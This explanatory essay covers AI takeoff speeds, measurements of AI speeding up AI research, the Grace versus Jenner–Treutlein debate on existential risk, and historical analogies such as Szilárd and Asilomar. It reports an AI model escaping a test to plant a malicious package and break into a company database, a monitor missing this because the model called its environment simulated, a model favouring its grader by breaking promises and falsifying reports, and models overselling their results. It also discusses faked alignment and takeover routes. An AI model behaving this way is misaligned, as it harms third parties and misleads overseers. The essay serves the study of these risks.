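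To make that dispute more concrete, Martin used a list of missing abilities from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: human-like understanding of language, learning that accumulates, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. Christiano would expect a system that was good at three of these and poor at the fourth to be reasonably capable. MIRI researchers would expect it to be much less capable, so adding the fourth would bring a leap in capability. Martin leaned toward Christiano's view but did not know how far to trust that intuition.

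Whether AI capabilities jump suddenly matters for safety research as well as forecasts. Some safety proposals have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. This might work even during a very fast takeoff if each system is only slightly more capable than its supervisor, but it would probably fail if the gap were large.

### AI research with AI in 2026

When AI Impacts asked for quantitative models of the feedback loop, there was little to measure. Davidson's takeoff model, built for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has since provided one. It is based on "effective compute", which combines computing power with the quality of algorithms. In 2026 researchers also began to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research.

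The most detailed measurement comes from a METR team that spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimate of the overall speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The evidence is also difficult to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

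Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from both training models on more computing power and improving algorithms. If algorithms had been providing half to two-thirds of it, they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labor, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. Cotra raises this to around ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

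Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, making progress 2.5 times as fast would take about 5.3 times the labor. If compute grows in step with labor, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. By this account, AI is directly responsible for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's objection is about compute used for experiments.

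This disagreement is about k. If steady progress means exponential growth in effective compute, doubling the pace means a higher percentage growth rate, which a k above 1 would produce. But a company's rising spending would also produce it, without any feedback from AI. A loop that needs ever more chips is also limited by how fast people can make and pay for them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That is the kind of evidence AI Impacts wanted, though it comes from one company over about a year.

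METR's report sharply changed some forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to imply that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than keep the world's best ones and have no AI. One of their methods assumes that progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further, and still puts this point no later than the end of 2027. Their full model, which includes feedback, gives a median of February 2027 if it is fitted only to the November estimate, and a later date if it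 is also fitted to a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

These forecasts bear on the feedback argument but give almost no support to the arguments for a discontinuity, because a year at twice the old pace puts AI only one year ahead of its trend. They also depend heavily on METR's report, so they do not independently confirm it. In November, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI is helping to build its successors. His remark is separate but vaguer evidence that a feedback loop exists at a second company, and it does not indicate how strong the loop is. The forecasting firm FutureSearch notes that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the warning thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

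AI is still much worse at doing research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each, and no internet access, to invent a new training technique. The researchers compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique, which apparently copied older ones, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and both oversold the results in their write-ups. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still failed to match it fully, so models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covered only one invention.

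*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar results from two case studies. Agents did all the engineering for research questions taken from unpublished papers, but the original authors rejected the findings. It cautions that most benchmarks of AI research use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder-to-check tasks to METR's tests in November. Newsroom America reports that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

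These results are compatible with METR's finding at Anthropic, because a tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. They show the uneven skills that AI Impacts' argument describes. The reply to that argument also holds so far, since people provide the judgment and already benefit from AI's strengths. But relying on people can become a bottleneck. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They also report that the share of the company's AI research led by AI rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

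Suppose AI does its part of a project almost instantly and people work at the same speed as before. If people do 10% of the work, the project goes ten times as fast as without AI. If they do 5%, it goes twenty times as fast, and if they do 1%, a hundred times. A steady rise in the automated share therefore speeds up the project most at the end, much as in the argument from payoff thresholds. In practice the gains would be smaller, because experiments also take time and computing power.

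Researchers disagree about whether the remaining steps are like the earlier ones. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual progression from coding assistants to autonomous researchers, and only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven of the 25 named computing power as a possible limit, which supports Tadepalli's view of the feedback loop. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. If good ideas require a conceptual breakthrough, the argument from one algorithm could still hold. The sample was small and not random, since 157 of the 182 people invited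 did not take part, and the interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

One researcher at a leading AI company suggested that the threshold for self-improvement is a model's ability to evaluate and rank its own answers. The researcher thought human time would no longer hold progress back after that point. A discontinuity would need this sort of abrupt change in k. Models can already check much of their own code and mathematics, so they have crossed the threshold in those fields. In November 2026, METR found that models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so they had not yet crossed it in every field.

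## Gaps in the basic case for existential risk from AI

Sudden progress would leave people less time to deal with dangerous AI, but it does not explain why AI would be dangerous in the first place. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual explanation as she had heard it in many conversations, then listed the places where she thought it was incomplete. The case has three steps:

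1. If people build superhuman AI systems, meaning ones somewhat more capable than the most capable human, any given system is likely to be goal-directed. That is, it will reliably choose actions because they bring about certain outcomes.
2. Those outcomes will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most such systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from people, either rapidly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

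Grace had not reviewed the literature, and she thought some of the gaps could probably be filled. She concluded that existential risk from AI was a reasonable concern, but she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Someone who gives each of the three steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 73% for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 60% gets 22%. Moderate doubts about each step can therefore make the conclusion much less likely, even if none of them refutes a step.

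Jenner and Treutlein (2022) replied in detail seven weeks later, in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*. They defended a slightly different claim, that AI development without big advances in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) would probably lead to an existential catastrophe eventually. They did not address how likely those advances are or how soon the catastrophe would come. A reader could accept their claim and still agree with Grace that catastrophe is not overwhelmingly likely.

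### What counts as having a goal

Grace's first objection is that "goal-directed" has several meanings. The strictest is utility maximization, which means always taking the action that scores best on one fixed ranking of outcomes, given what the system knows. A utility maximizer has a reason to control anything that affects its score, which could include every resource in the universe. Suppose one maximizer's goal is to make everything red and another's is to make everything a cube. They would fight over energy if either might run short, even though red cubes would satisfy both.

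No physical system can be a perfect maximizer, because the calculations are intractable. Real systems fall on a range, with an ordinary thermostat at one end and, near the other, a thermostat that funds research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Grace thought many useful systems could be much less like maximizers than people are. For example, a robot with a huge number of fixed rules, such as "if in the hallway, move north", could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new methods or trying to make itself more consistent.

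People who expect something closer to a maximizer cite three pressures: customers want systems that pursue objectives by themselves, training may produce such systems by accident, and inconsistent systems have a reason to make themselves consistent. Grace doubted that these pressures were strong enough to produce one. If a powerful maximizer is disastrous unless its goal is exactly right, a weaker one will cause smaller problems whenever its user describes a goal badly, so customers should prefer something less single-minded. Employers similarly often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She did not know what kind of system training naturally produces.

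Attempts at consistency can also fail. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and lowers the value of oranges to match pears, its preferences are still circular. Grace guessed that such failures were rarer than successes, but her wider point was that nobody had measured how strong the pressures are or how much goal-directedness a disaster requires.

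Jenner and Treutlein replied that the case does not need maximizers. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, and they think the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. Driving a car across town is safe enough. But a system that achieves something humanity currently cannot must find methods nobody has used, and most of those methods include steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people. People will want to achieve such difficult objectives, such as preventing all disease. Competition also makes objectives harder. Once one party uses a powerful AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs a system that can beat it.

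Evidence on this point came in September 2026, when Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model was given a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret data from a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 set out to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email provider instead. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one to enter a security company's database.

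These are the kinds of steps that Jenner and Treutlein described, including a search for resources, and the model took them to complete a narrow, assigned task. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between models. This looks more like recklessness in carrying out a task than an attempt to control the universe. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. But when Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

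Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models were right that the environment was fake.

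The incidents narrow Grace's first gap by showing that a system can cause serious harm in pursuit of a goal without being anything like a perfect maximizer. It is still an open question whether systems that stick to their assigned tasks would ever take control from people.

They also test her argument that customers will prefer restraint. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practiced on tasks with a legitimate obstacle, where it earned a reward only for accepting failure. The other went without this training and scored slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation. Employees found the second version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company is now reasonably confident that leaving out the extra training was a mistake.

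Customers can avoid harmful systems only if somebody notices the harm in time, a point Jenner and Treutlein made in 2022. They thought people might not notice outcomes getting worse, or that safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. In this case, though, Anthropic did find the problem and its newer models behave better, so trial and error worked, but after some real damage. Jenner and Treutlein consider it a crux whether trial and error will keep working until AI can take over alignment research.

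### How close is close enough

The second step requires AI systems' goals to be very bad, not just imperfect. Grace pointed out that people's values already differ, and that one person might reach different values after different periods of reflection. Human values therefore span a range, and a future shaped by an AI with values in that range need not be worse than one shaped by another person. Society can also manage a wider range of values through incentives, since even unusually evil people mostly behave well when it is in their interest.

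Grace also doubted that AI would miss human values by much. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is fragile because leaving out a single part could ruin the result. Without a dislike of boredom, for example, the preferred future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace compared this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on photographs almost never do. Similarly, a person listing human values from memory might forget boredom, but an AI that learned from many examples probably would not.

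Jenner and Treutlein accepted part of this. Let U be the true value of each outcome and U′ the value that the AI assigns to it, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. If s* is the best outcome and s′ is the one the AI chooses, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

The middle step holds because the AI chose s′ over s*. The loss is at most 2ε, so a difference that is small everywhere causes only a small loss.

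The guarantee no longer holds if the difference is small on average but large in a few cases. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans with true values from 0 to 90. The AI values 999 of them correctly but gives 100 to a plan worth 0, which tampers with the cameras so that everything looks perfect. The average error is 0.1, yet the AI chooses this plan and loses 90 points of value. Jenner and Treutlein expect errors like this because people can only reward what looks good to them, and a capable system may find ways to make bad results look good.

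They also replied to the example of faces. An image generator produces images like those it was trained on, but nobody has examples of superhuman performance to train an AI on. Developers could instead have an AI search for whatever an automated judge scores highest, but the image that a face detector of the time scored highest was not a face. Grace's comparison is therefore good evidence about systems that imitate people but weak evidence about systems that search for high scores.

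*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of error in a real training run. It tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers want or what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its answers during training. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one run that included no safety training.

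They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise.

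| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed the grader and went against the leadership in both cases. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator. The researchers also tested harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late version favored the grader's preference more strongly than the early version did. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less.

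Grace had suggested that developers might more or less get what they train for. These results show how that could be true and still cause trouble. During training, a model that serves the grader usually behaves the same as one that serves the developers, so the error is almost invisible. The error becomes large when what the grader rewards differs from what the developers want, much as in the camera example.

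The experiment covers only one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their method extensively before it gave reliable results. Its most important limitation is that the model had no safety training, which released models get. Wanting a grader's approval is also very different from wanting to control the world.

Anthropic has some evidence that safety training helps. It scored models from 1 (best) to 10 on biased reasoning, which includes explaining away evidence that an action is forbidden or harmful. A version of Mythos 5 from the middle of training averaged 5.2. Continuing training with more alignment tasks lowered the average to 2.8, while the released model averaged 4.1. Grace's gap about values has narrowed since 2022, because researchers have now seen errors that are small in training and large elsewhere. They don't yet know how far training can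 reduce these errors.

Neither side argued much about whether a system might understand that it is in training and pretend to share its developers' goals until it is free to pursue others. Grace accepted that such a system's real goals could be almost anything. Jenner and Treutlein thought such systems were likely without specific countermeasures, but did not try to show this.

Grace's last objection about goals is that they may be short-term. Somebody who mainly wants to win a timed chess game has no use for a long scheme to gather resources. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so customers may have little reason to pay for AI that does. Jenner and Treutlein replied that some human goals do extend that far, and that goals covering a few years are dangerous enough if an AI can take over within a year. Mythos 5 looked for money and broke into a company during a task where each test run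 involved only about 10 to 34 hours of work, so short-term goals do not prevent harm. Whether they prevent takeover depends on how long a takeover would take, so the gap remains until somebody settles the third step.

### Whether intelligence brings power

People often say that humans rule the planet because they are smarter than other animals, and that smarter machines would therefore rule humans. Grace thought this misidentified the source of human power. She compared Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built up over time.

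So an AI somewhat smarter than a person should not suddenly match the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann among them. AI systems would also need access to society's accumulated power. People may refuse to let them own property or vote, and the money they earn may go to their owners.

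Grace weakened this objection herself. She guessed that AI would be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, so it might benefit even more than they do from belonging to a large group. The first superhuman system is also unlikely to be alone, since Anthropic already runs tens of thousands of agents at once. But agents working for a company add to the company's power first, and whether they ever gain power of their own is a separate question.

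Jenner and Treutlein argued, without comparing AI to a single human, that people will keep building more capable systems and that these will eventually be able to overpower humanity, whatever a slightly superhuman system could do. One reader objected that the capability needed to overpower humanity keeps rising. A modern soldier could defeat far more Inca warriors than one of the 168 Spaniards who began the conquest of the Inca Empire could, yet no single soldier can take over the world today, because everyone else has better weapons too. People will similarly get better at controlling AI, partly by using other AI systems.

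One of the two authors agreed that their reply had not dealt with this well. The same author also described another way people could lose control, in which AI systems mostly obey the law and people still own everything on paper, but find it harder and harder to get the results they want. The gap remains open because continued progress would make AI more powerful, but the case also depends on AI's power growing faster than people's means of controlling it.

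### People with better tools

Human ability also improves as people get better tools. Grace observed that an AI agent making art would be far faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who used an image generator. She thought agents might have three advantages over people with tools: some abilities may not be available as tools, an agent can fit every part of a job to the final goal, and using one's own abilities is smoother than using a tool. The last matters mostly for quick, minor tasks, since someone making a large financial decision has time to get out a calculator.

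A reader of her post replied that if AI is better than a person, two AI systems will be better than an AI and a person working together, especially since AI systems communicate faster. This argument has become more persuasive as AI has sped up. Anthropic's agents already spend most of their time waiting for people, so companies have a strong incentive to remove the human. The reply narrows the gap for work where speed matters but applies less to rare, important decisions.

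Grace thought distrust would limit AI agents as well. If people cannot tell what a system's values are, they have a reason to give sensitive jobs to somebody else. That protection depends on recognizing untrustworthy behavior, which can be difficult. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model had written in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Other Anthropic safeguards would have stopped the attack, but the company does not use them in cybersecurity tests.

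### Whether taking over is worth it

Even an AI with selfish goals might not try to seize power. Grace noted that controlling the universe would help her find romance, but that the drawbacks make it a ridiculous plan. Whether it makes more sense for an AI depends on its chance of success and what it would gain or lose. Suppose a system scores its prospects under human rule at 90 out of 100, full control at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. If people are frustrating its goal and it scores its prospects under human rule at only 20, a 21% chance is enough.

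Jenner and Treutlein's main reply was again that people will ask for harder things, such as preventing anyone else from ever building an AI that destroys the world, which they thought would be harder than taking over. They admitted that this rested on "fuzzy intuitions" rather than calculation, so the gap is still open.

Grace also questioned how much advantage greater intelligence gives. Some tasks leave little room to improve on people, such as tic-tac-toe, where nobody can beat a good player, and weather forecasting, which chaos limits however clever the forecaster. Greater intelligence also doesn't always bring control. Elephants are smarter than gnats but do not rule them, and she cited estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Jenner and Treutlein answered that the case needs AI to excel only at some valuable tasks and at taking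 over, which deals with the tic-tac-toe and weather examples. They did not argue that there is plenty of room for improvement at taking over, because they expected most readers to agree.

### The same argument about corporations

Grace's final objection is that the whole case also applies to corporations. They pursue goals, those goals differ from what is good for humanity, and they can do things no individual can. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to destroy the world or take control of it. They do cause serious problems, but few people consider them an existential risk.

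Jenner and Treutlein replied that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. Each contains a small share of the world's people, who only partly share its goals and are hard to coordinate. AI systems may be able to grow in ability without these limits. Grace had anticipated such answers, and said that the original argument would then need to include the difference.

With that premise added, the comparison with corporations no longer refutes the case, but the case depends more heavily on AI becoming much more capable than large human organizations. Until it does, corporations are a reasonable guide to how people might live alongside powerful systems whose goals do not quite match their own.

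### Ten arguments

The three-step case is only one reason to worry about AI. In August 2024 Grace and Nathan Young published AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with counterarguments to each. The table gives one counterargument per row.

| Argument | How it leads to catastrophe | Counterargument |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | Capable AI systems with bad goals gain control of the future | The same reasoning seems to apply to corporations |
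| Second species | AI surpasses the abilities that let humans dominate other animals | Human dominance may come from shared culture |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People hand over most decisions because AI makes them better | People already use superior software without losing power |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also speed up human participation |
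| Human non-alignment | AI lets some people create a future that others find catastrophic | Anything that gives people power has this problem |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up dangerous technologies and gives more people access | Having such a technology may not make its use likely |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand the systems they build, so large accidents are likelier | People have long improved biological products without fully understanding them |
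| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies competition that harms everyone | AI's effect on competition is unclear |
| Large impacts | Very large changes bring a higher chance of very large harm | Electricity has large impacts and is not an existential risk |
| Expert opinion | Typical experts give extinction or similar loss of power a substantial probability | No expert group has shown skill at forecasting such distant events |

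Several of these ten arguments avoid the gaps in the basic case. The arguments about catastrophic tools and human non-alignment, for example, don't require AI to have goals of its own, so someone who rejects the first step entirely could still accept them. But AI Impacts notes that some of the ten describe the same route to the same disaster in different terms, so adding up a probability for each would count some risks more than once.

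### Trying the arguments on the public

Grace and Young wondered whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail to persuade other people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, from September 2024, describes four quick polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then estimated the chance again. An eleventh argument, used as a control, was introduced as a reason to fear AI, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

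The first poll presented each argument with counterarguments. Of the 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The main poll left out the counterarguments, and 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%, apparently meaning percentage points. If the 20% and 15% are shares of all 500 people, about 100 raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. If each direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 7% of the time, so even the small overall rise is uncertain.

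The arguments that raised estimates most were human non-alignment, catastrophic tools and loss of control via speed, all of which involve familiar human activity getting out of hand. The basic case, competent non-aligned agents, was in the next group. The argument from expert opinion did worst. One reader suggested this was because it mentioned a figure of about 5%, while people's estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. Someone who began at 24% and trusted the experts would lower their estimate.

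The music argument had the third-worst effect on estimates but the third-best rating for being compelling. People may have meant that it was a good argument about music, in which case the rating did not measure what AI Impacts wanted to know. The answers also depended on the form of the question. People gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons, which included ranges such as "under 1%", and changed their answers more often when they used a slider, because it is hard to select the same number twice on one.

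Grace called the polls "small and scrappy" and had not carefully checked the data. With eleven arguments and 500 people, only about 45 people read each argument, so a few different answers could reorder the ranking. The results don't show which arguments are sound, but they suggest that a single short argument changes few people's estimates, and that adding counterarguments or changing the answer format can affect the result more than the choice of argument.

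## What past risks, conquests and natural designs suggest about AI

Grace's comparison of AI with corporations is an argument from analogy, and AI Impacts has studied several other analogies in more detail. An analogy is good evidence only if the two cases share a feature that produced the outcome in the old case, and no difference between the cases cancels that feature's effect in the new one.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a Washington roundtable in February 2026 where experts often compared AI with nuclear weapons because both could cause a catastrophe. But sharing that feature doesn't mean the methods of controlling nuclear weapons would work for AI. Those methods work partly because bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Advanced chips are scarce too, but a trained AI model is a file that people can copy. Controls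 on chips might slow the training of new models, but they could not recall a leaked one.

In a report on the development of the atomic bomb, Ord (2022) recommends treating that history as a traveler's account of a nearby land rather than a map. The history can alert people to dangers they had not considered, though events may go differently next time.

### Acting before the danger arrives

Some people doubt that AI safety work can succeed, because it has features that few successful efforts share. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out that such successes could be rare either because these efforts usually fail or because people rarely make them. Only a high failure rate would be a reason for pessimism. Grace examined two well-known efforts, and the table shows how closely each resembles AI safety work as it looked in 2015.

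| Feature of AI safety work | Szilárd's patent, 1934 | Asilomar conference, 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is new | Mostly | Partly, since dangerous microbes already existed |
| Few leading scientists are concerned | Yes, for at least five years | No, leading biologists organized it |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The solution has few other uses | Partly | Mostly, though it improved laboratory safety |
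| There is little feedback | Probably | Probably |
| Work starts at least 15 years ahead | Plausibly | No, the experiments were already possible |

The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction eleven years before the first nuclear weapon and over four years before anyone discovered fission. Britain's War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed to do so in 1936. Szilárd may have wanted to hide the idea or to interest the military in it. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Grace's study, the patent achieved neither aim.

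In 1939 and 1940 Szilárd had more success in persuading physicists and journal editors to withhold results that might help Germany. The effort largely ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on how many neutrons fission releases. Its publication led several powers to start weapons programs. Szilárd's efforts could probably have been expected to slow the German program, but it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, which led to a government committee but apparently not to the later acceleration of American work.

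Szilárd's story shows that someone can foresee a radically new technology a decade ahead, when most experts are uninterested. It is poor evidence that early action reduces danger, because his actions did not clearly change the outcome. The failure of secrecy is a better analogy for AI, because one refusal was enough to end a voluntary agreement, and AI also has many developers who could refuse. But Joliot-Curie's paper alerted governments to a possibility they had not taken seriously, whereas governments already know that AI matters. The episode is therefore more relevant to voluntary restraint than to whether a company can protect its technical secrets.

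The Asilomar conference concerned recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from a common gut bacterium. Because other scientists were worried, he decided not to put the combined DNA back into living bacteria. In July 1974 a committee he chaired asked biologists to pause some experiments of this kind, and apparently all of them did. The conference ended the pause in February 1975 and proposed safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding. Companies also followed the guidelines voluntarily.

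The feared dangers turned out to be close to nonexistent, so the guidelines never faced a real test. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) considers what would have happened if the dangers had been real. In its example, organisms escape from laboratories once a month and precautions halve that rate. The precautions halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but if the first escape would destroy civilization, they only delay it by about a month. Grace was also unsure whether the scientists would have closed down a large area of research that seemed only moderately dangerous, since they wanted to resume their experiments and avoid regulation.

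The reasons biologists complied matter more for AI than the fact that they did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* covers six cases, including Szilárd's and Asilomar. Self-governance seems likelier when the field is small, the risks are salient, the government might step in, and respected scientists and gatekeepers such as journals support it. AI now has respected scientists who are worried and governments that might act, but its leading developers are large competing companies that don't depend on public research grants. Asilomar is therefore evidence that researchers can pause for seven months while they write rules, but only weak evidence that rival companies would accept a long or costly pause.

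### Looking for more people like Szilárd

In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), Rick Korzekwa looked for other early efforts to address threats. He spent about half an hour on each of 20 leads and scored them out of 10 for how closely they resembled AI safety work. He gave how far ahead people had acted twice as much weight as the lack of feedback and ten times as much as the severity of the threat. None of the 19 cases he could score beat Szilárd's 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning about antibiotic resistance came closest, at 7.11, while Asilomar scored 5.7. The ranking is very uncertain, since more than half of the cases had plausible scores above Szilárd's. Korzekwa found no clear match but thought six cases deserved further study.

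These scores measure resemblance, not success, so they can't show that early efforts tend to fail. They do suggest that people have rarely attempted anything like AI safety work. If so, the shortage of famous successes is only weak evidence that such work will fail.

The main difference between these cases and AI safety work, as people usually describe it, was that the cases offered more feedback. Even efforts that seemed to have no feedback had some. Switzerland, for example, planned its mountain defenses against invasion partly by watching other countries' wars. Korzekwa suggested that feedback may be so common that AI developers will get it too, or that AI may be an exception because people must control a powerful system on the first try.

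Developers get some feedback now, as Anthropic did when its models broke into real systems during tests. The analogy with past efforts holds as long as lessons from such failures apply to the next model. It would no longer hold if a system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, because people could not learn from that failure and try again.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

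*When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* (Harlan Stewart, AI Impacts, 2023) collects five cases in which scientists considered whether their own field might cause a global catastrophe.

| Feared event | Basis for judging the risk | Risk someone would accept | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An atomic bomb ignites the atmosphere | Physical calculation | 3 in a million | The test went ahead |
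| Recombinant DNA creates a deadly germ | Mostly intuition | No figure | A pause, then guidelines |
| A particle collider destroys the Earth | Theory and astronomical evidence | From 2 in 100 million to far less | The collider ran |
| Messages into space attract hostile aliens | No agreed method | No figure | No agreement |
| Advanced AI escapes human control | No agreed method | Perhaps 2 in 100 | Development continued |

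The figure for the atomic bomb comes from a conversation that the novelist Pearl Buck recalled having with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of 3 in a million equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, later denied that anyone had found such a probability and said ignition was impossible.

For the collider, one group of physicists calculated a risk of at most 2 in 100 million and called this a safe limit. The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this still allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would approve the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion per year, even without counting future generations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he might accept a risk as high as 2% from AI if it would answer humanity's greatest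 questions. A 2% risk equals about 160 million expected deaths and is more than six thousand times Compton's limit.

Compton's figure was the most risk he would tolerate, while the collider figure was an upper bound on a risk that the physicists thought was probably much smaller. The comparison still supports Stewart's point that scientists who named a limit in earlier cases chose a tiny one.

The safety case for particle colliders provides almost no evidence about how dangerous AI is. Physicists were confident because they had a well-tested theory, and because cosmic rays had been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. AI researchers have no comparable theory or evidence. Recombinant DNA is a closer match because biologists couldn't calculate the risk either. They responded by pausing some experiments.

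The absence of these catastrophes is also only weak evidence that scientists decide well, because nobody would be here to study the mistake if the atmosphere had ignited. Good physicists can also overlook a reaction. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released well over twice the expected energy because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would stay inert. Kent recommends that experts with no stake in a project agree on acceptable risks well in advance. That recommendation applies wherever the people who would benefit from research also judge whether it is safe, even if none of these cases is like AI.

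### Small forces that took large territories

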